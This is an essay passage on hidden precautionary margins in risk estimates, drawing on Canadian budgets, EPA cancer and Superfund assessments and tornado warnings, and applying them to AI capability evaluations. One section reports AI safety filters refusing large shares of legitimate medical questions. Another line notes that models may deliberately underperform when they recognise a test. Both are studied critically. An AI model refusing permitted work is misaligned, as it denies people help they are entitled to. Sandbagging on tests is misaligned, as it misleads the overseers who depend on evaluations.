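Canada's experience suggests that declaring a margin doesn't stop people from hiding another one. Officials had a published reserve, but it was too small to protect them from the blame they expected, so they kept adding hidden margins of their own. An AI developer that publishes a margin but treats every missed danger as unforgivable will probably get padded reports too.

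The steps of an AI evaluation also resemble those of a Canadian budget. Test scores correspond to the private economic forecasts, and the judgement about what those scores mean in the real world corresponds to the department's calculation of revenue from the forecasts. Canada published the private forecasts, but Mühleisen and colleagues complain that outsiders couldn't tell honest errors from hidden caution because the department said little about how it calculated revenue from them. Similarly, a developer that publishes its scores but doesn't explain its judgement leaves out the step where padding is most likely. Amazon's preset thresholds left less room for padding, much as legal formulas did for Canada's transfers.

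Small margins can add up to a large one, and the total grows faster when they multiply. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, for example, each expert estimated ten factors. If the factors all multiply together and each expert raises every factor by 10% to be safe, the estimated damage is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as high, even though no single estimate would look unreasonable.

The audits themselves are harder to copy. Joyce could compare 11 forecasts of the same kind of revenue with 11 verified outcomes, whereas AI evaluators change their tests every few months as models become too capable for them. Governments had announced each measure they spent money on during the year, so O'Neill could adjust for that spending, but nobody has a comparable figure for the attacks that a developer's safeguards prevented. Even with these advantages, auditors couldn't agree on the size of Canada's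 hidden margin, so outsiders are unlikely to work out an AI evaluator's margin from results alone.

Capability evaluations also won't necessarily be biased in the same direction as the Canadian forecasts. A government safety institute that fears an inquiry after a disaster is in much the same position as the Canadian finance department. A developer's own team, whose report can trigger a costly pause, is more like a European ministry whose plan is just over the deficit limit and which can avoid a penalty for now by making its forecast more optimistic.

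## What padded numbers do to decisions

Evaluators who pad the numbers in a report are guessing how much caution its readers need. The same report may reach the developer, a government and several companies that want to use the model, and they don't all need the same amount.

### Readers with different costs

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. Without the precaution, the average loss is pL. Under the cost-loss rule, the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

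Each of the three users below would lose 100 if a certain harm occurred. The evaluators believe its probability is 2% but report 12%.

| Cost of the precaution | User acts above | Decision at 2% | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| 30 | 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

The padding changes only the middle user's decision. That user spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2, and anyone else whose threshold is between 2% and 12% would also spend more than the expected loss they avoid. Everyone else makes the same decision with or without the padding, so no user who follows the rule gains from it. Finding out later may not help, as when Canadian ministers learned of surpluses too late to spend them.

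The middle user's threshold of 10% was already cautious, since it implies a loss ratio of 9. Reporting 2% as 12% multiplies the odds by about 6.7. If the evaluators pad every report by that factor, the user will take the precaution whenever the evaluators believe the risk is above 1.6%, a threshold that would suit someone with a loss ratio of 60.

Users who follow the rule don't need to add anything for uncertainty about the probability itself. *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser on how US agencies assessed cancer risks, gives the example of a chemical that scientists are 90% confident has a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 10% confident has a risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000, which is the number to compare with C/L. Agencies at the time would have used 1 in 10,000, which is about five times too high. The most likely figure,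 1 in 100,000, would have been too low by nearly half.

### Counting the same caution twice

In the running example, evaluators with a loss ratio of 9 report 16.4 points of uplift when their best estimate is 10. A developer with the same loss ratio who mistakes 16.4 for the best estimate will add the same margin again and prepare for 22.8 points. That is the 99.5th percentile of the evaluators' distribution, which would be the right level for a developer with a loss ratio of about 190.

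The waste depends on how many people add a margin. In this table, the developer loses 9 for each point of uplift that its safeguards don't cover and 1 for each point of unneeded protection:

| Margins added | Safeguards prepared for | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 points | 20.0 |
| One | 16.4 points | 8.8 |
| Two | 22.8 points | 12.9 |
| Three | 29.2 points | 19.2 |

Two margins are worse than one but much better than none, and a third removes nearly all the benefit. Adding one margin too many increases the loss by 4.1, while adding one too few increases it by 11.2. So if a developer doesn't know whether a reported figure already includes a margin, and can only add the full margin or nothing, it should add the margin whenever it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that the figure is a plain best estimate. Careful developers will therefore rightly double-count quite often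 when evaluators don't label their numbers.

### Multiplying cautious assumptions

Margins also compound when people multiply padded factors, as in the ransomware example. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if assessors double each of five independent factors, their risk estimate will be 32 times too high.

Assessors who use a high percentile for every factor have the same problem. Suppose four independent factors are each lognormally distributed, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2 (0.69 on the natural log scale). The 95th percentile of each factor is about 3.1 times its median, so multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives about 96 times the median of the product. But the 95th percentile of the product is only about 10 times its median, because all four factors are unlikely to be high at once. On the log scale, the combined margin grows in proportion to the number of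 factors, while the standard deviation of the product grows only with the square root of that number.

| Factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 times the median | 3.1 times the median | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 96 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 89,000 | 37 | 1 in 10 million |

The amount of padding in a chain of cautious assumptions depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. If the four factors always rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the result. Anyone estimating the padding therefore has to ask whether one underlying cause, such as a much better AI model, could raise all the factors at once.

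Nichols and Zeckhauser describe many places where assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a high value:

- They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity.
- For one group of factories that emitted benzene, they used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions often trap pollution near the ground.
- They calculated the highest individual risk for a person who spends a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.
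- They used the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones.
- They converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates from mouse data about 13 times.

In one study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered only two options for each of three assumptions, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

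That ratio probably overstates the padding. Nobody knew which assumptions were right, and an assessor who thinks two options are equally likely should report their average, which is much nearer the high option than the low one. If each of the three choices had the same effect and both options were equally likely, the highest estimate would be only about seven times the mean. That is still a large margin, but most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates would be a correction.

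### When padding changes the order of risks

If evaluators exaggerated every risk equally, readers could at least tell which was the largest. But evaluators who report a high percentile add more to the risks they understand least. Take two risks with normally distributed estimates:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 90th percentile | Chance of being above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10 | 2 | 12.6 | 0.6% |
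| Risk B | 6 | 8 | 16.3 | 13% |

Risk A is larger on average, but risk B is larger at the 90th percentile. If harm rises steadily with the size of the risk, a developer with enough staff to work on only one should choose A, but it will choose B if it sees only the padded figures.

B can still deserve priority. If values below 15 do no harm and values above 15 are disastrous, B is about 20 times as likely to cause a disaster. To see this, the developer needs to know each one's chance of exceeding 15. Ranking them by 90th percentile happens to give the right order here, but it would still put B first if the threshold were 8, which A has an 84% chance of exceeding and B only a 40% chance.

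Nichols and Zeckhauser call a similar error the "chemical A mistake". Chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer per year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Anyone who compares the worst cases will avoid B, even though its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. When two chemicals are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, banning the one with the higher upper bound can lead people to use more of the one that does more harm.

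Their main real-world example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in gasoline. Critics argued that with less lead, gasoline would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. For benzene, the EPA had studied workers exposed to several hundred parts per million and extended the results in a straight line to several parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near existing exposures, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing the two estimates made benzene look worse relative to lead than it was.

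But the EPA cut lead despite this comparison. Even with all the cautious assumptions, the estimated benzene risk from service stations was fewer than four cancer cases a year, and further analysis suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene emissions overall. So the example shows only how uneven padding could have reversed a decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a review by John Morrall, which found that rules against cancer risks tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules did. Uneven padding would produce that pattern, but so would voters fearing cancer more than accidents.

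### What cautious figures did to toxic-waste clean-ups

Better measurements come from Superfund, the US program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. In *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) recalculated the risks at 141 sites, using mean values in place of the EPA's cautious ones for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and the amount people swallow. The EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as those based on means. Because the errors multiply, three values that were each three times too high would be enough to produce this gap, and few people would guess its size from any one of them.

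If the EPA had used mean values, clean-up would have been optional at more than 40% of the sites where it was required. This is the clearest evidence that cautious figures can change a large share of real decisions, but it comes from a recalculation, and the EPA might have cleaned up many of those sites anyway. The full effect could also be larger, because Viscusi and colleagues left other cautious assumptions in place.

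Better estimates wouldn't have fixed everything. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied 130 clean-ups and found that political factors and biases in how people perceive risk largely explained the target risk levels regulators chose. Regulators also didn't distinguish between risks to people who lived near a site and risks to people who might live there one day. The Independent Institute, a think tank, published a review of the two economists' book that gives the example of two sites where a clean-up would cost $200 million. It would probably save one person from cancer at one site and four at the other, because more people live near the second site.

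Treating a possible future resident as a certain one adds a margin, but leaving that person out would make the estimate too low. An assessor who cared equally about both errors would multiply the risk by the chance that somebody moves in. *The Superfund Debate*, a more critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that judging risk by the number of people exposed gives little protection to small groups living next to slow-moving pollution, and notes that the EPA has since addressed many of the problems. Some risk assessors, including an official whose reply to Congress appears in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, rejected the charge of exaggeration altogether.

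### Legitimate requests that AI safeguards block

When an AI developer adds a precautionary margin to its misuse filters, much of the burden falls on people with legitimate requests. The developer may choose that margin deliberately, for reasons unrelated to padded reports, but a margin widened because of a padded report burdens users just as much.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has filters that look for dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The company intended to send flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an Anthropic product manager said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the filters could also catch legitimate science. In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". More than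 95% of sessions were unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

An average over all sessions hides the effect on people who work in biology and medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same biomedical questions. On the text tests, the other models refused at most 0.4% of questions. Fable 5 refused far more:

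| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist board questions) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Fable 5 got 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered right. When refusals are counted as failures, it scored 79.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. A medical student would therefore have received more correct answers from Opus 4.8, the older, weaker model. Many of the refused questions concerned basic biological mechanisms, and the refused RareBench cases included many children with inherited metabolic diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the RareBench prompt in case its phrasing had triggered the filter, but Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

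These refusals were worse for users than Anthropic's design implied. If the filter had passed the MedQA questions to Opus 4.8, users would have lost very little, because that model answers nearly all of them correctly. But Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the models through Anthropic's API, found no sign that this happened in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded. Under the cost-loss rule, a developer needs a much better reason for a wide margin on a filter when a false alarm means no answer than when it means a slightly weaker one.

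Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept blocking virology and toxicology. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters on that model, released in July, triggered 5% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. A developer can get such reductions by accepting more risk or by building a better filter, and users notice the same improvement either way.

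Comparisons between models suggest that filters could be much better. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models identical prompts from biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by how often it refused, but its refusals best matched the danger of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 did 65% worse on this match than earlier versions, without getting better at detecting requests that could serve both good and harmful purposes. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, likewise concludes that developers can make models refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more harmless ones.

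A broad filter can also reduce safety by blocking people who defend computer networks, because they ask many of the same questions as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses data from a real cyber defense competition to examine how often models refuse defenders' requests. Tests that count every refusal as a success can't detect this harm.

Anthropic now lets some users have a narrower margin. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for its current model, the filters still send many biology and cybersecurity requests to weaker models, but teams with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards. This fits the cost-loss rule, since a verified laboratory loses more from a blocked request than a casual user does and is less likely to misuse the answer. A developer can make such exceptions when the margin is in the filter, but a margin added to the estimate of danger affects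 everyone who relies on that estimate.

### Whether repeated warnings lose their effect

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly said they were treating a model as dangerous without being sure it was. Nobody seems to have measured whether people now take these declarations less seriously. Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted something similar for cancer regulators, but didn't test it. They expected policy makers who learned that assessments were inflated to discount them and rely more on what was affordable or politically convenient.

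Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested a similar idea on tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes. They measured casualties but not whether people ignored the warnings.

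For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of 17 weather events, and asked what they had done. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, people had about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Only 11% of the people sampled responded to the phone survey, and 17 events provide only about 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, regardless of the number of respondents. It also isn't clear why the ratio would matter, because people didn't know what it was. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though most of the areas had ratios above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution and note that a lot of earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes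 found no such effect.

*Cry Wolf Effect?*, a later and larger study by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, analyzed four surveys from 2016 of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. The real false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they had taken action after a warning. People guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses didn't correlate with the real ratios. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to act.

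Chance alone doesn't easily explain why the two studies disagree. Trainor and colleagues' result implies that the odds of acting on a warning in a county where every warning is a false alarm would be about 0.14 times the odds in a county with no false alarms. For the same comparison, Lim and colleagues' figures from the first two surveys imply a 95% range of roughly 0.75 to 4 times, which excludes so large a drop. The studies covered different regions and years, and many people in the later one may have misremembered what they did. False alarms may weaken people's response to tornado warnings, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do.

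The effect is even harder to predict for AI. People warned of a tornado soon find out whether one came, but hardly anyone learns whether a model that a developer treated as dangerous really was. People may therefore trust developers' declarations of danger for longer than they would trust tornado warnings that kept proving false. Readers who do lose trust will have little evidence for deciding how much to discount the next declaration.

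### Trends that padding hides

Padding that never changed would exaggerate a trend without hiding it. But evaluators' loss ratios can change after a scandal, a new law or a change of management. Here are three models that the same team might evaluate in successive years, reporting the quantile that suits its loss ratio each time:

| Model | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Loss ratio | Report |
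|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 9 | 16.4 |
| Second | 12 | 5 | 3 | 15.4 |
| Third | 12 | 5 | 19 | 20.2 |

The evaluators believe that danger rose between the first two models and then stayed the same, but readers will think the second model is slightly safer than the first and the third is much more dangerous than the second.

Something similar happened with tornado warnings. After 2012, the National Weather Service issued fewer false alarms, but it missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters were as skilled as before but had set a higher threshold for issuing a warning. Someone who looked at only false alarms or only missed tornadoes would have thought forecasts were getting better or worse, depending on which they chose. Analysts could work out what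 had happened because the Weather Service records both kinds of error, whereas AI evaluators can rarely count either.

Padding can also make estimates fall as researchers learn more, even if the danger stays the same. Nichols and Zeckhauser think such exaggeration is likely to be greatest early on, when data are weakest. By the time the estimates fall, an agency may already have chosen its priorities. In the late 1970s the EPA gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant because of emission estimates that were about five times its final ones.

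Developers sometimes change the threshold as well as the margin. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers who compare its verdicts from before and after that report need to check whether any difference is due to the model or the threshold.

Anthropic made another change easier to follow in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. It said that the model's cybersecurity filters enforced the same policy as those on Claude Opus 5, but would have a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around them while it worked on reducing false alarms. Users who had more requests blocked could therefore tell that Anthropic had widened a margin and hadn't changed its policy on what to block, though it didn't say how much wider the margin was.

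## The case for leaving caution inside the estimate

Regulators of toxic chemicals argued about building caution into estimates long before AI evaluators did. In 1994 a committee of the US National Research Council could not agree on how cautious the EPA should be when it estimates cancer risks, and printed the two positions as appendices to its report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*.

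The dispute was about "defaults", the standard assumptions the EPA uses to fill gaps in the evidence. One default is that cancer risk falls in a straight line with the dose, including at very low doses that scientists haven't studied. Finkel (1994) proposed in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* that when scientists consider several assumptions plausible, the EPA should adopt the one that gives the highest risk estimate. He proposed replacing it only when experts generally agree, on persuasive evidence, that another assumption has become the most cautious plausible choice. He argued that the public would rather waste some money than lose lives to an underestimated risk.

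Two other members of the committee, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but thought Finkel's test for replacing one was so hard to pass that it would discourage research and keep estimates high. They argued that the officials who manage a risk should decide how much caution to apply, and that assessors should disclose any such judgement they have to make.

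AI evaluators also have to choose between theories. Zhang and colleagues found that AI help made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer, while Hong and colleagues estimated that it multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by only about 1.4. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the multiplier for a real attack is near 4 and a 70% chance that it is near 1.4. Under Finkel's rule, they would start from 4. McClellan and North would have them report both figures with their probabilities. The mean is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2.2, but both sides objected to reporting only an average when the theories behind it are incompatible.

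### Estimates that start too low

Unadjusted test results usually understate what a model can do, so evaluators who raise them may make them more accurate. Weak elicitation can hide most of an ability, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. Models may also do worse on purpose when they recognise a test. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when this happens.

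Finkel gives a mathematical reason why best guesses can be too low. When a quantity can't fall below zero but might be very large, its mean is above its median, and the gap grows with uncertainty. This table shows the effect for lognormal beliefs, including the two cases he discusses, factors of 10 and 25:

| One standard deviation is a factor of | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times the median | 3.1 times the median |
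| 10 | 14 | 44 |
| 25 | 178 | 199 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 1,900 |

If the uncertainty is a factor of 25, the 95th percentile is roughly equal to the mean. At a factor of 100, the 95th percentile is far below the mean, so a figure that seems cautious is too low for calculating expected harm.

In 1989 Finkel argued that critics' claims about the EPA were more exaggerated, and less well documented, than the EPA's own estimates. By 1994 he was using the mathematics of skewed beliefs to dispute the charge that multiplying cautious assumptions produces absurdly high results. Whether he is right depends on how uncertain each assumption is. With four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, the product of the 95th percentiles is about 37 times the mean of the result. If each is uncertain by a factor of 25, the ratio is only 1.6. The later recalculation of Superfund risks suggests that the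 critics were right about at least those sites.

Forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
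| Todd, score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

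Superforecasters have the best records at predicting world events, but they and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low.

A few forecasts were too high. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very fast progress, which they later revised to about 75%. A reader who lowered their forecasts in response would soon have had to raise them again. In November, after an unexpected acceleration, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers forward to 2027.

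These are forecasts of future progress, whereas an evaluator mainly estimates what a model can do now. They support a larger allowance for growth between evaluations, but are weaker evidence that today's scores are too low.

Experts on biological risk have made mistakes in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on that test. Anyone still using 0.3% because the milestone seemed years away would have had a fifth of the risk that the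 experts' own beliefs implied.

The institute then asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median predictions with the share of novices who completed the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
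| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

An evaluator who raised a laboratory estimate because AI forecasts usually run low would have made the estimate less accurate. The trial provides weaker evidence about how much AI helped. The respondents' medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.3. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.3 for the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the prediction.

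The right correction has probably changed direction since then. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 people with AI models in the cloning task had used DNA fragments and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models' wrong advice may therefore have held people back more than their lack of laboratory skill did, and 2026 models give better advice.

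The record supports raising many estimates, but by the equal-cost test these increases are all corrections, not precautionary margins. If evaluators publish each correction separately, they can revise the correction for laboratory skill without changing the one for weak elicitation. If they instead raise the estimate out of a general sense that AI surprises people, nobody can tell which part of the adjustment was wrong.

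### Whether a declared margin survives

People who favor hidden caution often worry that a declared margin won't last. Anyone who wants to release a model sooner can argue for cutting a declared margin, but not one they don't know about. The hidden caution in Canada's budgets, for example, lasted for years. Anthropic dropped its declared 6x buffer after 13 months, though there is no sign that anyone bargained it away.

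But declared margins can last too. Canada's published reserve survived a change of government. The US Clean Air Act has long required air pollution standards to provide "an ample margin of safety". Finkel cites a 1987 court decision that let the EPA set limits below a level the agency had already found safe, to allow for scientific uncertainty. An official who wants to cut that margin has to change the law or persuade a court. An AI developer's margins are easier to cut because the developer can rewrite its own policy.

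Partial cuts to the margin may also do less damage than hiding it. In the running example, with a loss ratio of 9, halving the margin raises the developer's expected loss from 8.8 to 11.1, while hiding it raises the expected loss to 12.9 if the developer adds a second margin. Hiding the margin is better only if bargaining would remove at least about two thirds of it. That could happen at a company desperate to release a model, and removing the whole margin would raise the expected loss to 20.

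The EPA's safety margins drew criticism even though they were hidden inside its risk estimates. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, the US government objected in its 1990 Regulatory Program that risk assessments concealed arbitrary margins of safety, which responsible officials should choose openly. Because nobody had stated how large the margins were, the EPA's defenders couldn't easily show that they were reasonable. Four years later, critics and defenders still disagreed about whether the EPA's estimates were too high.

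Evaluators who hide a precautionary margin in an estimate also make a decision nobody asked them to make. McClellan and North warned that when an assessment produces a single cautious number, whoever picks the assumptions effectively sets the policy. The public can't hold evaluators responsible for a bad choice it doesn't know they made. Once readers discover the hidden margin, they may discount honest reports, including those from other evaluators.

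Finkel wanted the EPA to tell readers that its figures were deliberately cautious, and to describe the uncertainty so that officials could openly choose how cautious to be. His argument therefore supports cautious estimates that are labeled as cautious, not estimates padded without telling readers.

### Readers who want a verdict

A decision-maker who has to approve or delay a model may have little use for a probability. They can take "a 16% chance of being over the threshold" as permission to go ahead, but they can't read "over the threshold" that way. Evaluators who expect readers to ignore everything except the verdict have a reason to make the verdict cautious.

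Finkel and his opponents argued about this using the example of a trip to the airport. Finkel imagined a traveler who doesn't know whether the ticket counter will have a 20-minute line or no line. He argued that she would plan for the long line rather than ask for a best estimate in between, because arriving late is much worse than arriving early.

McClellan and North thought most people would rather know the possibilities and how likely they were. In their example, the drive to the airport normally takes about 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance that the trip takes over an hour. A traveler who could catch another flight an hour later could allow 35 minutes and accept roughly a one-in-five chance of missing the plane. Someone whose next available flight is a week later could allow more than an hour. An adviser who says only "allow an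 hour" makes the same choice for both travelers.

In 1994, McClellan and North offered this as their own judgement, without citing any experiments. They were recommending a full probability analysis based on the most extensive data on cancer potency and exposure, but they knew of no major regulatory decision that had used one.

The survey by Parry and colleagues gives some evidence that people can respond to probabilities by degrees. Respondents estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak given different hypothetical results of a new laboratory trial. If 5% of novices completed the core tasks without AI, the median estimate was 0.3% when 5% completed them with AI, 0.7% when 25% did, and 1.3% when half did. But the respondents were experts and skilled forecasters who had no decision to make. The survey can't rule out that an executive with a launch date might treat 0.7% and 1.3% the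 same way.

Evaluators can give readers a verdict without changing the estimate. A developer could publish a rule that it treats a model as over the threshold whenever the estimated chance that it is over exceeds 10%. The evaluators would then report "16%, so the stronger safeguards apply". A busy executive can read only the verdict, while a government with a different tolerance for risk can use the 16%. The rule also makes it harder to dismiss 16% as unlikely, because the developer decided how to respond to such a figure before anyone knew the result.

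Some philosophers and statisticians think assessors can't avoid weighing the consequences of error, because they have to decide whether to accept a hypothesis. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, replies that hypothesis testing is a poor model for risk assessment, and defends value-neutral assessments. Evaluators who report a 16% chance haven't accepted or rejected a hypothesis. Reporting a probability reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because evaluators still make many smaller choices about methods, and caution can affect those too.

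### Bounds on events that have never happened

Evaluators have no past catastrophes against which to calibrate an estimate, so a bound such as "the yearly risk is at most 1%" can seem more honest than a figure such as 0.3%. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Reporting only the median would suggest far more agreement than there was.

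An upper bound shows what the evaluators consider unlikely, but it doesn't show where below the bound they think the truth is. McClellan and North describe how the bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde, at a concentration of one part per million, fell as researchers learned how much of the chemical reached the tissue where cancer might start:

| Evidence used | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
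| Default assumption | 1.6 in 100 | Possibly zero |
| Measurements in rats | 2.8 in 1,000 | Possibly zero |
| Measurements in monkeys | 3.3 in 10,000 | Possibly zero |

The upper bound fell nearly 50-fold, but the table doesn't show how far anyone's best estimate fell. A scientist who had always thought the risk was about 1 in 10,000 could have agreed with all three rows.

Bounds also need a stated probability. Finkel distinguishes the "level" of caution, which is how unlikely the truth is to exceed the reported figure, from the "amount", which is the distance between that figure and the central estimate. In the running example, reporting the 95th percentile keeps the level the same, but the amount is 8.2 points when the standard deviation is 5 and 1.6 points when it is 1. Finkel complains that the EPA implied its figures were 95th percentiles when its combined assumptions could produce more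 cautious ones.

An evaluator who can state a useful bound has already judged some probabilities. Saying that a yearly risk is "at most 1%" means judging that higher values are unlikely, whereas "at most 100%" is useless because it is true of any risk. If the judgement behind a bound is rough, the bound is rough too. The evaluator can usually also give a central estimate, or a range of central estimates if experts disagree.

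Finkel rightly points out that a central estimate isn't enough either. An official who receives only a central estimate doesn't know how bad the plausible bad cases are, so can't choose a sensible margin. If the official always multiplies the median by five, the result is the 99th percentile when the uncertainty is a factor of 2, but only the 76th when it is a factor of 10. Finkel concludes that assessors should explore the cautious end of the range themselves, since they have the evidence.

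Evaluators can account for uncertainty without merging the estimate and the precautionary margin. Hong and colleagues published both a central estimate of how much AI helped and a range around it, so readers can use either. When evaluators can't choose between theories, they can report the chance that each is true. For example, they might think there is a 10% chance that a risk is 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that it is close to zero. Reporting only "at most 1 in 100" would hide their view that the risk is probably close to zero, and reporting only the mean of 1 in 1,000 would hide the possibility that it is as high as 1 in 100.

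## Ways of reporting the estimate and the margin separately

Evaluators can take a precautionary margin out of their estimate without making the developer's decision any less cautious. In the running example, the best estimate of uplift is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 5 and the threshold is 15. A developer with a loss ratio of 9 could follow either of these rules:

- Add safeguards if the 90th percentile for uplift is above 15 points.
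- Add safeguards if the chance that uplift is above 15 points is more than 10%.

Both rules lead to the same decision for any smooth distribution. The evaluators think there is a 10% chance that uplift is above its 90th percentile, so if that percentile is above 15, the chance that uplift is above 15 must be greater than 10%. In the example, the 90th percentile is 16.4 points and the chance of being above 15 is 16%, so the developer adds safeguards under either rule.

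For a loss ratio of k, the matching probability is 1/(1 + k). A reader with a loss ratio of 3 would act above 25%, and can compare that directly with 16%. Readers with a different threshold need more than the 16%, but they can work out their own answer if the evaluators publish the whole distribution:

| Threshold | Loss ratio | Reader acts above | Chance of being over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
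| 15 points | 9 | 10% | 16% | Act |
| 15 points | 3 | 25% | 16% | Don't act |
| 12 points | 3 | 25% | 34% | Act |
| 18 points | 9 | 10% | 5% | Don't act |

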